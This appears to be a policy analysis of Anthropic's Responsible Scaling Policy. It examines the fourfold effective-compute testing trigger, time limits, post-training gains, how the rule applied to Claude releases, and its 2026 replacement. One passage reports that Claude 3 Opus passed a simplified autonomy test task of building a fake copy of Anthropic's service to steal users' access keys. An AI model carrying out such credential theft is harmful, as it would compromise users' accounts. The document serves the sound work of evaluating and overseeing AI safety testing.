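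The review described the trigger as a fourfold jump in "computing power", and Anthropic shortened it to "4x the compute" in 2024. Under a literal reading of either summary, a company that reached a fourfold increase in effective compute mainly through better methods would not have to run the tests.

### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained in its change log that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer to require. Detailed testing methods could also go out of date as research advanced. By then, the company had found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain around the buffer.

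Anthropic replaced the fixed number with a more general argument. After the full tests, it had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. It also had to forecast informally how much those methods might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks, by the next round of tests. These forecasts serve much of the buffer's purpose, and they can differ between biology and computer hacking, where abilities may grow at different rates. But Anthropic still described forecasting as an open research question and hoped to improve its forecasts enough to rely on them for judgements about risk.

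In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the October announcement, one reader complained that the change replaced red lines based on test results with the personal judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests. The first reader withdrew part of the complaint but still thought the earlier condition, such as passing half the autonomy tasks, was more objective. That seems right, although the old policy had also let Anthropic decide, after a warning, that the test had been too cautious. The change removed a number that outsiders could have held Anthropic to, though Anthropic had never been able to show that the number was correct.

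Without the buffer, the remaining case for a fourfold interval is mostly practical. A twofold interval would have meant a round of tests about every three and a half months at the historical pace. Anthropic had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, which is a fairly good argument against a twofold interval. The case against a sixfold interval is weaker, because it would have left older results in use for longer but there was no longer a fixed buffer for it to exceed. Legislators could still choose a fourfold interval the way regulators choose how often to inspect a factory, by weighing the burden of inspection against the harm that might develop in between. But they could not claim that a model tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute would stay a known distance from danger.

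### Smaller intervals and the "1x" rule

In version 2.2, Anthropic let its Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase if tests put a model just below a threshold. The limit would last until the level 3 safeguards were ready. This restored some of the buffer's protection where it was most needed, and it required only a judgement that the model was close to the threshold. However, the officer did not have to impose a limit, and Anthropic gave no formula for setting one.

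Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. Its "1x" rule applied when a model needed level 3 security that the company did not yet have. Anthropic could keep such a model under interim protections that gave equivalent assurance, such as storing it on an isolated network. During pretraining, it would compare any new model with the restricted one and pause training if the new model reached the same effective compute. Training could resume once the level 3 security was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for the new model, even if the separate safeguards for releasing a model were not ready.

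The new model may reach 1x with far fewer FLOP than the restricted one, and a limit on raw compute would not detect this. But the rule has no margin for measurement error. If Anthropic underestimated a half-trained model's effective compute by a third, the model would have 1.5 times the restricted model's effective compute when it measured 1x. A law that copied the rule could allow for an error of that size by requiring the pause at a measured 0.67x, though this would sometimes stop a model that was still well below the limit.

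## Gains after pretraining and the calendar clock

A developer can make a model much more capable without further pretraining, and a measurement taken during pretraining will miss the improvement. Anthropic therefore added a time limit to its fourfold rule. Version 1.0 of its policy required testing every three months. From version 2.0, the policy required testing after six months of gains had accumulated. At average rates of progress, the time limit would have run out before the fourfold threshold was reached, so it would have triggered most of the testing.

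### How a finished model improves

A pretrained model has abilities that a plain question may not bring out. For example, it may get a long calculation wrong if it answers at once but right if it works through the steps. Developers can ask for those steps, fine-tune the model on worked examples, or connect it to a calculator or a web browser. They can write a program, called a scaffold, that runs the model repeatedly and keeps track of a long task. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

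Some of these methods use very little compute compared with pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on mathematical word problems. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model to judge whether a solution was correct, then used it to choose the best of 100 attempts. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning the copy used about 0.05% of the original training compute. However, each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

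People outside the company can also make some of these improvements, months after a model's release. Anthropic allowed for this in version 1.0 by defining a level 3 model as one that was dangerous immediately or could become so with post-training for less than 1% of its total training cost. If a released model was later found to pass the warning tests, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The 1% rule was a sensible way to include cheap future gains, but testers could only apply techniques they already knew.

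### From three months to six

Version 1.0 included better fine-tuning techniques in its definition of effective compute, but the measure it suggested, loss on a test set, was poorly suited to detecting the gains from them. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or use tools changes how it answers, but doesn't necessarily improve its prediction of ordinary text and may make that prediction worse. Anthropic therefore relied on the three-month limit to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

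In version 2.0, Anthropic separated the two kinds of progress more clearly. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and it defined an increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model. Under the time limit for later gains, it would treat a model as notably more capable once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model's effective compute had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise metric for these gains. It described combining them with effective compute in a single metric as an ongoing area of research.

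Version 2.2 did not keep this separation everywhere. Anthropic included post-training gains in the growth of "effective training compute" for its thousandfold threshold on the speed of AI research. Without those gains, two years of average progress would increase effective compute about 140-fold. A company can use one term in two senses if its staff know which applies, but in a statute the difference between 140-fold and 1,000-fold would probably lead to litigation.

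Anthropic lengthened the time limit mainly because the three-month cycle left its teams too little time for thorough tests. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic said the delay improved its elicitation. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to reason step by step.

This is a fairly strong reason for the change. By Anthropic's rough estimate, post-training improves models threefold a year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Leaving one good technique out of a test can matter more than the difference between three and six months of these gains. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting improved results on some mathematical tests about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would, although they found smaller gains with more recent models. A thorough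 test every six months could therefore measure capabilities better than a hurried one every three. However, the longer limit also allowed more pretraining progress between tests, and Anthropic had no guarantee that its teams would spend the extra time on elicitation.

The new wording was also vague about timing, since Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due but did not say how often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the 2024 revision, objected that this did not guarantee a full assessment every six months. In the comments, the critic gave the example that if Anthropic checked every two months, it might find nothing due at 5.5 months and not check again until 7.5 months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy thought the text already promised an assessment at least every six months. The critic accepted that this was surely the intention,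 but wanted a commitment clear enough to compare with other companies'.

Another commenter thought the revision was meant to set when tests start, since a company can't know in advance how long they will take. Under the old wording, Anthropic arguably had to finish each round within three months of finishing the last. Version 2.2 has a one-month target for the tests and decision, and under it results could arrive seven months after the previous assessment without breaking the rule. A legislator who copied the time limit would need to specify a start date and a completion date.

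### The two conditions at average rates

Anthropic put average annual progress from 2018 to early 2024 at 35-fold, multiplying 4.2-fold growth in raw compute by a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency and its informal threefold estimate for post-training. The forum critic suspected that the post-training figure was too high.

These rates show how the two conditions would have worked together. Excluding post-training gains, effective compute rises fourfold about every 6.7 months. The table uses these industry-wide averages to calculate the rise over several intervals, but no individual company improves this smoothly.

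| Time since the last full assessment | Gain in effective compute | Post-training gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 6.7 months | 4.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 7.5 months | 4.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 9.3-fold |

At the average pace, effective compute rises only 3.4-fold before the six-month limit runs out. The fourfold condition comes first only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year. Under the old three-month limit, the growth needed was more than 256-fold a year. The fourfold condition therefore mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as a single training run much larger than the last one. It is still useful for these, because a company can make such a jump within weeks of a full assessment.

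The table also shows that the 2024 revision raised the combined gain between assessments from 2.4-fold to 5.9-fold at the average pace. In a less typical case, a model falls just short of both conditions, with nearly a fourfold rise in effective compute and nearly six months of post-training gains, and is up to 6.9-fold ahead of the last model tested. The same calculation gives 5.3-fold under the three-month limit.

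The 5.3-fold gain would just have fitted inside Anthropic's original sixfold safety buffer, leaving room for a further 1.14-fold rise during testing. A 6.9-fold gain would have exceeded it. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision, and nothing it published suggests it made this calculation. But the calculation shows that a legislator can't assume the later policy's fourfold ratio and six-month limit are compatible with the earlier policy's sixfold buffer.

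Calendar time is easy for outsiders to check, but it protects less when progress speeds up. At twice the average pace, six months would bring the 35-fold combined gain that once took a year. METR found in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is evidence that such a speedup can happen, although the finding may not apply to every kind of task. Calendar time also doesn't account for a single large advance. If a technique worth a tenfold increase in training compute appeared just after an assessment, a model just short of the fourfold mark could be nearly 40-fold ahead before the next assessment.

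### Expressing a technique as training compute

Davidson and his colleagues had already proposed a way to measure these advances, in a paper that Anthropic cited in version 2.0 for the broad range of techniques it meant. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a new prompt makes a model trained with compute C perform as well as a model trained with 5C does without it, the gain is five. This is close to Anthropic's definition of a K-fold rise in effective compute, applied to an improvement made after pretraining.

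The paper's estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Each is based on a case where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the technique's value. Most of the techniques reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than 20-fold. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The table gives five of the paper's examples.

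| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | None on translation, over 20-fold on mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9-fold on some mathematical tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10-fold on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
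| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained judge | Over 26-fold on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, then taking the most common answer | Over 6-fold on two science and mathematics tests, over 2,000-fold on two harder ones | 10% | At least 16 times |

The very high figures are less reliable. For some of them, Davidson and his colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. One agent scored 39 percentage points higher on a question-answering test than a simpler agent. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with roughly ten times the training compute, had added 15 points, so they estimated the agent's gain at 10^(39/15), or about 400-fold. If GPT-4 had gained 20 points instead, the same method would have given about 90-fold. They called the estimate very uncertain because two models were not enough to fit a reliable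 line.

For the last technique in the table, the straight-line method estimated a gain of about sixfold on a test of simple word problems and 1.2 million-fold on one of harder mathematics. The paper describes some of these figures as implausibly high. A large figure can mean that the technique is very good, or that extra pretraining barely helps with that test, so a developer would need an enormous amount of it to match even a modest improvement. Researchers are also more likely to publish comparisons that make their technique look good.

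The combined gain from several techniques is also hard to estimate. Multiplying the gains on mathematics from tools, chain-of-thought prompting and the trained judge gives a total gain of more than 4,600-fold. Much of that is probably double counting, because a calculator prevents some of the mistakes a judge would catch. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually well below the product, but had too little data to estimate by how much.

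The method is still useful, and there is good evidence that techniques requiring little compute can improve a model as much as a large increase in pretraining. But the gain from one technique may depend on the task, the size of the model and the other techniques already in use. Anthropic's estimate of a threefold annual gain was an average over all of these, and the company's six-month limit applied whether or not the estimate was correct.

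### Reasoning models and the 2025 reversal

Anthropic's estimate covered progress up to early 2024, before reinforcement learning became a much larger part of training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found how to scale up post-training effectively for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and required only a small fraction of the additional compute.

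Epoch AI estimated that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining spending to $20 million, leave post-training spending unchanged, and match the result. The estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

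The figure also doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold rise in effective compute. Epoch AI estimated how much less pretraining a developer needs for the same result, whereas effective compute measures how much more compute the old method would need to match the new model. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two measures differ if a technique's benefit changes with scale. If larger models gain more from reasoning training, the effective-compute figure will be higher.

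OpenAI's 2025 models show how gains after pretraining can affect a trigger based on pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large pretrained model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's and, extrapolating from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, finds that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as that trend predicted, or better. Pretraining still worked, but developers could get larger gains for less money elsewhere.

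GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to put more post-training into a smaller model. Earlier GPT models had grown about a hundredfold with each full generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

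Suppose Anthropic's later rule had applied to OpenAI, and OpenAI had fully tested GPT-4.5 at release. GPT-5 appeared a little over five months later, inside the six-month limit. Unless better pretraining methods had more than made up for its smaller training run, it would also have been below the fourfold threshold. The rule would then not have required a new assessment, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered one. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI released other models in between and had its own policy. But both are flagship models from a leading developer, so the case is hard to dismiss as a rare exception.

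GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Their training compute therefore grew at most about 1.6-fold a year, far less than the 4.2-fold in Anthropic's estimate. If efficiency still improved 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would take about eleven months to rise fourfold, nearly twice the time limit.

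Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. It cited one estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would equal pretraining after eight months, and continued growth at that rate would soon require enormous increases in the total budget. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Raw compute may again become a better guide to which models are most capable, but it would then include a large amount of post-training compute that a measurement taken during pretraining would not include.

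The same growth undermines the 1% rule in version 1.0. Most of the techniques in the 2023 review cost less than 1% of the original training, so the rule would have covered them. If reinforcement learning costs a tenth as much as pretraining, or just as much, someone who stole a pretrained model could make it much more dangerous by spending well over 1%. Fewer attackers could afford this, but a legislator would have to decide which attackers to consider and update the percentage as costs changed.

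### Whether one number can cover these gains

Multiplying the gains from separate techniques is the least promising way to build a single measure, because it counts some gains twice. Developers could instead score the finished system, with its fine-tuning, tools and scaffold, and estimate how much training compute a baseline model would need to match it. Ho and his colleagues did something similar when they combined benchmark scores for 179 released models into a capability scale. The scale reflects post-training as well as pretraining, since both affect the scores.

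Scoring the finished system would have reduced the problem that GPT-5 illustrates, because the developer would no longer ignore its largest source of improvement. But this approach needs a better baseline than a plain pretrained model, which can't carry out some tasks that agents can, such as running code and correcting it over many steps. No amount of extra pretraining would close that gap, so the agent's gain has no meaningful equivalent in pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent with another. A developer could give several models of different sizes the same post-training and scaffold, fit a curve to their scores, and use the curve as the baseline. This would cost more than tracking loss during pretraining, and the developer would have to rebuild the baseline whenever its standard methods changed substantially.

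A finished system's performance also depends on how much computation it uses for each task. In another experiment in the 2023 review, a coding model that generated a million candidate programs beat one that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but generated only a thousand. The smaller model's effective compute depended on how many programs it wrote, even though its parameters stayed the same. Any rule would have to specify how much computation testers may use for each task.

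The right budget depends on the danger. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a thousand times as much computation costs ten dollars, which would hardly discourage someone trying to build a weapon. The same multiple would cost far more for a company running millions of copies of a model for its own research. The same budget could therefore be too low for misuse by an individual and unrealistically high for automated research.

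Even with a fixed budget, an average across subjects can hide a large gain in one of them. A developer could avoid this by measuring each dangerous subject separately and starting the full tests when any one passes fourfold. It would then have several measures of effective compute, each with its own curve and errors, and would get more false alarms than with an average. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable if they lead only to more testing, but they would be harder to justify if passing the threshold imposed expensive duties.

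The compute-equivalent gain also has a more limited use. Davidson and his colleagues proposed tracking how the gain from the best available techniques grows over time. A developer could apply the best methods from each year to the same set of models and measure the improvement. The result would still vary by subject, but it could replace Anthropic's informal threefold estimate and show when six months had become too long to wait between tests. It would not predict the next large advance, so a developer would still need to retest when one appeared, even if the six months were not up.

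## How the trigger was applied to Claude releases

Anthropic used the fourfold trigger for nearly two and a half years. The clearest published example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic concluded that the model's effective compute had risen less than fourfold, so the full tests weren't required, but it ran safety tests anyway. It didn't publish the ratio. The case is good evidence that a company can apply such a rule, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether Anthropic measured effective compute correctly.

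### From a quick check to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a two-stage procedure. Staff first made a preliminary assessment, using automated tests to compare a model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If the model was "notably more capable", because of either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later gains, it needed a new comprehensive assessment. Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, not the last release, small increases added up. If three releases in a row each raised effective compute 1.8-fold, the third would have 5.8 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model and would need a comprehensive assessment.

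In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to argue that the model was safely below each capability threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse. If Anthropic could not make a convincing case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, add the level 3 safeguards and check whether the model needed level 4.

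Staff then wrote up the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the report's argument was convincing, ideally within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable. If they chose to release the model, they first sent the decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, as the policy required. The policy did not require either body to approve the release.

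In the comments on Anthropic's announcement of the new procedure, one reader objected that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the two executives could only accept or reject a report that already argued the model was below the threshold, so they had a veto but could not overrule a worrying finding. The first reader accepted this. The reply is a fair reading of the text, but the report's writers still worked for the executives who judged it. The Responsible Scaling Officer was also a senior executive. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over the role that month from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer.

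The preliminary assessment had much less oversight. If staff found that a model was not notably more capable, no further testing was necessary, so there was no Capability Report to send to the executives, the board or the Trust. The effective-compute calculation could therefore determine whether anyone outside the testing teams looked closely at the model, yet the policy contained very little about how to document the calculation.

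### Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, went through what Anthropic called its first full test of the evaluation process. The section on catastrophic risk in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes the tests but doesn't mention effective compute. Anthropic ran several rounds of tests covering biology, hacking and autonomy on a version of the model that refused less often. Some rounds used versions from earlier in training.

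On autonomy, the model failed at least three of the five tasks and so stayed below the 50% warning mark. Anthropic had simplified some of the tasks, reasoning that a model that failed the easier version would also fail the full one. The model passed a simplified version of one task, which was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys. On one hacking task, it succeeded 30% of the time, but only with substantial hints, and expert reviewers were not concerned.

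One of the biology warning signs was a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1, an earlier model, on either of two sets of questions about dangerous biology. Like the trigger, this test compares a new model with an older one, but it doesn't require converting the result into training compute. The new model did not improve that much on either set. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, so Anthropic suspected that its testers had not brought out the model's full abilities.

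Anthropic gave its board and the Trust a report on the evaluations before the release. An internal team that looks for weaknesses in the tests added notes on abilities the testers might have missed, and Anthropic summarised these notes for the US Department of Commerce.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed about three and a half months later. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* states that the model improved on Claude 3 Opus but did not reach the fourfold threshold for the full protocol. That statement is consistent with any increase below fourfold, such as 1.2-fold or 3.9-fold.

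Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved considerably on Claude 3 Opus without reaching the threshold. On an internal test in which models fix bugs or add features to real software, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 50.4% to 59.4%. The coding result is more worrying because Anthropic's autonomy test for the new model was similar to this coding test.

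Anthropic may have got the ratio right despite the coding result. Much of the gain may have come from training after pretraining, which loss on a test set would largely miss, and success on a particular task can rise quickly while general performance improves slowly. Anthropic thought the gains in risk-related areas were consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques it had applied. But if a model can improve this much at something close to a dangerous ability without reaching the trigger, either a fourfold interval was too wide for that ability or effective compute was a poor way to track it.

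The gap did little harm in this case because Anthropic tested the model anyway, covering the same broad areas as for Claude 3 Opus. It set warning levels in advance and planned to convene a council that included outside experts if the model exceeded any of them. The model exceeded none. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial study of the model's autonomous abilities. Anthropic explained that regular testing helped it improve its methods, and it cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit to test models before any major release. Those commitments would have applied at any level of effective compute.

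Version 1.0 also required tests every three months, and it is harder to tell whether Anthropic met that rule. More than three months had passed since the release of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic may have retested the model that spring, which would have restarted the three-month period, but the addendum cites only the fourfold threshold to explain why the full tests were not due. A reader of Anthropic's May 2024 reflections on the policy had already asked whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards. Without an answer and the date of the last test, an outsider could not tell when the next one was due.

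### The later releases

The table lists the main Claude releases from March 2024 until the month in which Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule.

| Release | Date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Full tests in several rounds, some during training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Below the fourfold mark; tested anyway |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Comprehensive tests under the policy |
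| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | An assessment in several stages; released at level 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Tests in line with the policy; released at level 3 as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Both conditions restated, including the fourfold mark; released at level 3 as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Tests on weapons and automated AI research under the policy |
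| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Tests "mandated" by the policy |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Judged below the threshold for automating entry-level AI research |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why a score-based measure can be more useful than a FLOP count. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* groups it with the company's smallest models, so it presumably took much less compute to train than Claude 3 Opus, and a rule based on raw compute would probably have missed it. Yet it solved 74% of the problems in the internal coding test, nearly twice as many as Opus.

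By early 2025 the assessment had become a standard process. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's description of several stages. In one, the Frontier Red Team tested the model for specific abilities and wrote a report. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has separate sections on autonomy, hacking and third-party assessments, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has long sections on biological weapons and automated AI research.

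No two consecutive releases in the table are much more than four months apart, so if Anthropic had fully assessed every model, the six-month limit would never have run out. At average rates of progress, Anthropic released new models more often than either condition would have required an assessment. In practice, the trigger was therefore mainly a backstop, for instance for a model that Anthropic kept for internal use.

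Effective compute could still determine whether a release like Claude Opus 4.1 needed a comprehensive assessment. Opus 4.1 appeared less than three months after Claude Opus 4, so the six-month condition is unlikely to have applied. Under the two conditions restated in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*, such a model needs a comprehensive assessment only if its effective compute has risen fourfold, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one.

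The condition that applied to Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to determine. In the abstract of its system card, Anthropic describes one set of tests as mandated by the policy, which could be true under any of the conditions. If the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about two months had passed, so the requirement must have come from a fourfold rise in effective compute or from the officer. If it was Claude Opus 4, six months had just passed, and that alone could have triggered the requirement.

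By then Anthropic had also begun to use a simpler comparison. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised that for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, it would write a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. This commitment names a model instead of using a ratio. "Clearly exceeding" is vague, but people outside the company can at least compare the two models. Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the company replaced the fourfold rule.

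### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The company found four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. In one domain, it relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing the tests around the sixfold buffer. It also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the policy's text could be read as requiring an update.

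The change of tasks matters because the first policy required the board to approve updates, so a team that changed the tests without an update also bypassed the board. Anthropic thought the new tasks measured the same ability better, and it may well be right. It later removed the problem by no longer listing the tests in the policy, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

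*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* initially rejected the claim that the old text was ambiguous and accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own threshold. It retracted this after other commenters went back to the original wording. One commenter raised a more lasting problem, that five tasks are a small sample. If Anthropic picked five tasks at random, a model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer about 32% of the time and would appear to be below the 50% mark.

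The disagreement over the missing elicitation techniques was sharper. Anthropic believed that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. The post's author disagreed, quoting Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but argued that the model was so far below the thresholds that better techniques would not have made it reach them. The author agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached them. The employee's explanation is more convincing than the published wording, but it depends on a wide margin below the thresholds, which shrinks as models improve.

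Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It addressed three of the four shortfalls at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the deadline, stopped prescribing the autonomy tasks and dropped the fixed buffer. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice, by starting to track such gaps systematically. Changing a badly designed rule is sensible, and Anthropic was open about doing so, but a company that had broken a statute would have to persuade the legislature or the regulator to change it.

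None of the four shortfalls concerned the measurement of effective compute. Anthropic may have checked its calculations and found no problems, but the first policy specified so little about the calculation that a reviewer would have had trouble finding a breach. A reviewer can count the days since the last test, but can't identify a wrong slope or set of weights unless the policy specifies what they should be.

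### How often "routinely" was

Anthropic promised to make preliminary assessments "routinely" but set no firm date, so a full assessment could be delayed beyond six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* invited the company to promise a full assessment at least every six months until it changed the policy.

The vagueness of "routinely" affects the fourfold condition too. At the average pace in Anthropic's figures, effective compute rises about 1.5-fold in two months. If staff checked every two months, a model just under the fourfold threshold at one check could have about six times the effective compute of the last fully tested model by the next. A single large training run could produce a bigger increase. The policy did include a plan to track effective compute during pretraining, and loss is easy to measure, so Anthropic may have checked much more often, though the word "routinely" did not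 require it to.

The post also considers whether the policy would be good enough if other companies adopted it, which its author calls the LeCun test after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI. A company that wants to find out whether its models are dangerous will probably interpret "routinely" sensibly, but one that considers testing a waste of time could check once a year and claim to have complied. A statute likewise has to work for companies that disagree with it.

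The author thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but expected that even with a firm date for the checks, companies would eventually need to test the final version of each model before release. The author acknowledged that such testing delays releases, which gives companies a reason to rush it. Anthropic was already testing its major models before release, under pressure from its own commitments and a fast product schedule.

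### What outsiders could check

People outside Anthropic could read its test results and judge whether a model seemed dangerous. The British and American AI safety institutes also jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and METR assessed it separately. These tests were designed to measure what the model could do, not how much its effective compute had risen, so they could not confirm that Anthropic had correctly judged whether a model met the fourfold threshold.

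With a published ratio, readers could at least have seen whether a model was so close to the threshold that a small error in measuring loss could change whether it crossed.

Outsiders also didn't know exactly how Anthropic calculated effective compute. Suppose a company trains a small model on far more text than is most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. The model takes three times as many FLOP to train as a larger, more efficiently trained one and gets the same score. Its effective compute is the same as the larger model's if the company infers it from the score, but three times as high if the company multiplies the FLOP count by a standard figure for the efficiency of its methods.

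The choice of method also affects the next model. Suppose the company fully tests the small model, then returns to the more efficient approach and triples the FLOP again. Effective compute rises ninefold if inferred from the score but only threefold if calculated by multiplication, so a company using multiplication would not run the full tests. Version 2.2 of the policy clearly defined effective compute by performance, but version 1.0, which applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was looser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was faster and cheaper to run than Claude 3 Opus, which suggests it was smaller, so the choice of method could have changed its ratio significantly.

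In version 2.2, Anthropic promised two further checks on its compliance. Staff could anonymously report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report was about the officer. An employee who thought a ratio was wrong could therefore have reported it. Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, which it said nobody had done before for a policy of this kind. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had made a preliminary assessment and that the executives had received a report, but would not necessarily have to recalculate the effective compute.

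## What replaced the trigger in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the fourfold rule with a publishing schedule and a judgement about whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Its reasons had little to do with how well effective compute worked, so the removal is weak evidence against the measure. The changes to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research are more informative. The company first defined the threshold in terms of effective compute, reworded it three times in under five months, and then tracked progress towards it with an index of test scores.

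### Risk Reports and "significantly more capable"

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, rather than one with each release. Each report sets out how these models might contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests showed, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

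Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. This phrase has no number attached, unlike the older term "notably more capable", which included the fourfold threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still sets no testing ratio and mentions the fourfold rule only in its change log.

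Anthropic has also changed which earlier models a new model is compared with. Version 3.0 used those in the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 uses every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document published with a release. Suppose three successive releases after a Risk Report each raise effective compute 1.5-fold. Under version 3.0, the third is 3.4-fold ahead of the models in that report. Under version 3.4, it may be only 1.5-fold ahead, because it can be compared with the second release. This is reasonable if every system card contains a thorough analysis, but if several in a row do not, small increases could add up to a large one without a thorough analysis of the risks.

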